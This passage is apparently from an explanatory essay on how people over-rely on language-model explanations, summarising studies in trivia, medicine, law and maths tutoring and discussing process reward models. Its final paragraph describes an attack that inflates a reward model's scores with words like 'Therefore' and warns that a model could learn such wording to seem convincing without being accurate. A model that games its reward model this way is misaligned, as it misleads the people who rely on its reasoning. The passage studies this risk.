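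In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025), 308 people answered questions with the help of a language model. When the model explained its answer, people relied on the answer more, whether it was right or wrong. They relied less on wrong answers when the response included sources or when the explanation contradicted itself. People can therefore use an explanation to catch a mistake if the mistake is visible in the text.

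More reliance isn't always a bad trade. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 questions right. Without steps, people accept 70% of its right answers and 50% of its wrong ones. With steps, the figures rise to 85% and 65%. These percentages are invented, but they follow the direction of the experiment:

| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Without steps | 56 | 10 |
| With steps | 68 | 13 |

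People accept 12 more right answers and three more wrong ones. That is an improvement for trivia questions, but for questions about drug doses, the harm from the three extra errors could outweigh the benefit of the 12 extra right answers.

Doctors can be misled by a language model's errors even after training in how to use AI. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) gave six cases and advice from a language model to 44 doctors who had taken a course on using AI. Half of the doctors received advice with errors planted in three of the cases. That group scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the group whose advice had no planted errors. Because both groups had advice from a model, the experiment measures the damage from bad advice and doesn't show whether AI helps doctors overall.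 Hospitals also wouldn't tolerate errors in anything close to half of cases, though such frequent errors should have made the doctors more suspicious.

In law, the results depended on the tool. In *AI-Powered Lawyering*, Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues (2025) had 127 law students complete six tasks without AI, with o1-preview, or with Vincent AI, which looks up legal sources. Both tools raised productivity in five of the six tasks. o1-preview, a reasoning model, deepened the students' analysis but also introduced some invented material. Work done with Vincent AI contained about as much invented material as work done without AI. This agrees with Kim and colleagues' result on sources and suggests that a legal argument needs a link to the actual case more than additional reasoning steps.

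Students have a different problem because they are supposed to learn the reasoning. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave almost a thousand Turkish high-school students different kinds of help with mathematics. Those with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot did 48% better in practice sessions than students without one, then 17% worse in an exam without AI. A version that gave hints written by teachers largely avoided the later loss. In that experiment, relying on the chatbot harmed students even when its steps were right, because they could copy the steps without understanding them.

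A PRM could help with the errors, though not with the copying. A tutor or a medical program could mark the doubtful steps, and visible warnings of this kind reduced people's reliance in Kim and colleagues' experiment. But unmarked steps would then look verified. SPRM located 48.6% of the first errors in flawed Omni-MATH solutions and accepted 60.2% of the sound solutions. At those rates, readers would see false warnings on about 40% of the sound solutions and might soon ignore the marks. In about half of the flawed solutions, the first error would be unmarked or the mark would be in the wrong place. PRMs trained on mathematics have also helped little in law, where readers would most need help.

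Training a model with a PRM could also make it more convincing to readers without making it more accurate. In Tiwari and colleagues' attack on the smallest Skywork PRM, the tokens that raised its scores were typically formatting and connecting words such as "Therefore" and "Thus". Those words also make an argument sound more logical to people, and a model could learn to use them to get higher scores. These experiments didn't compare people's trust in a model trained on step scores with their trust in one trained only on answers, so the size of this effect is unknown.
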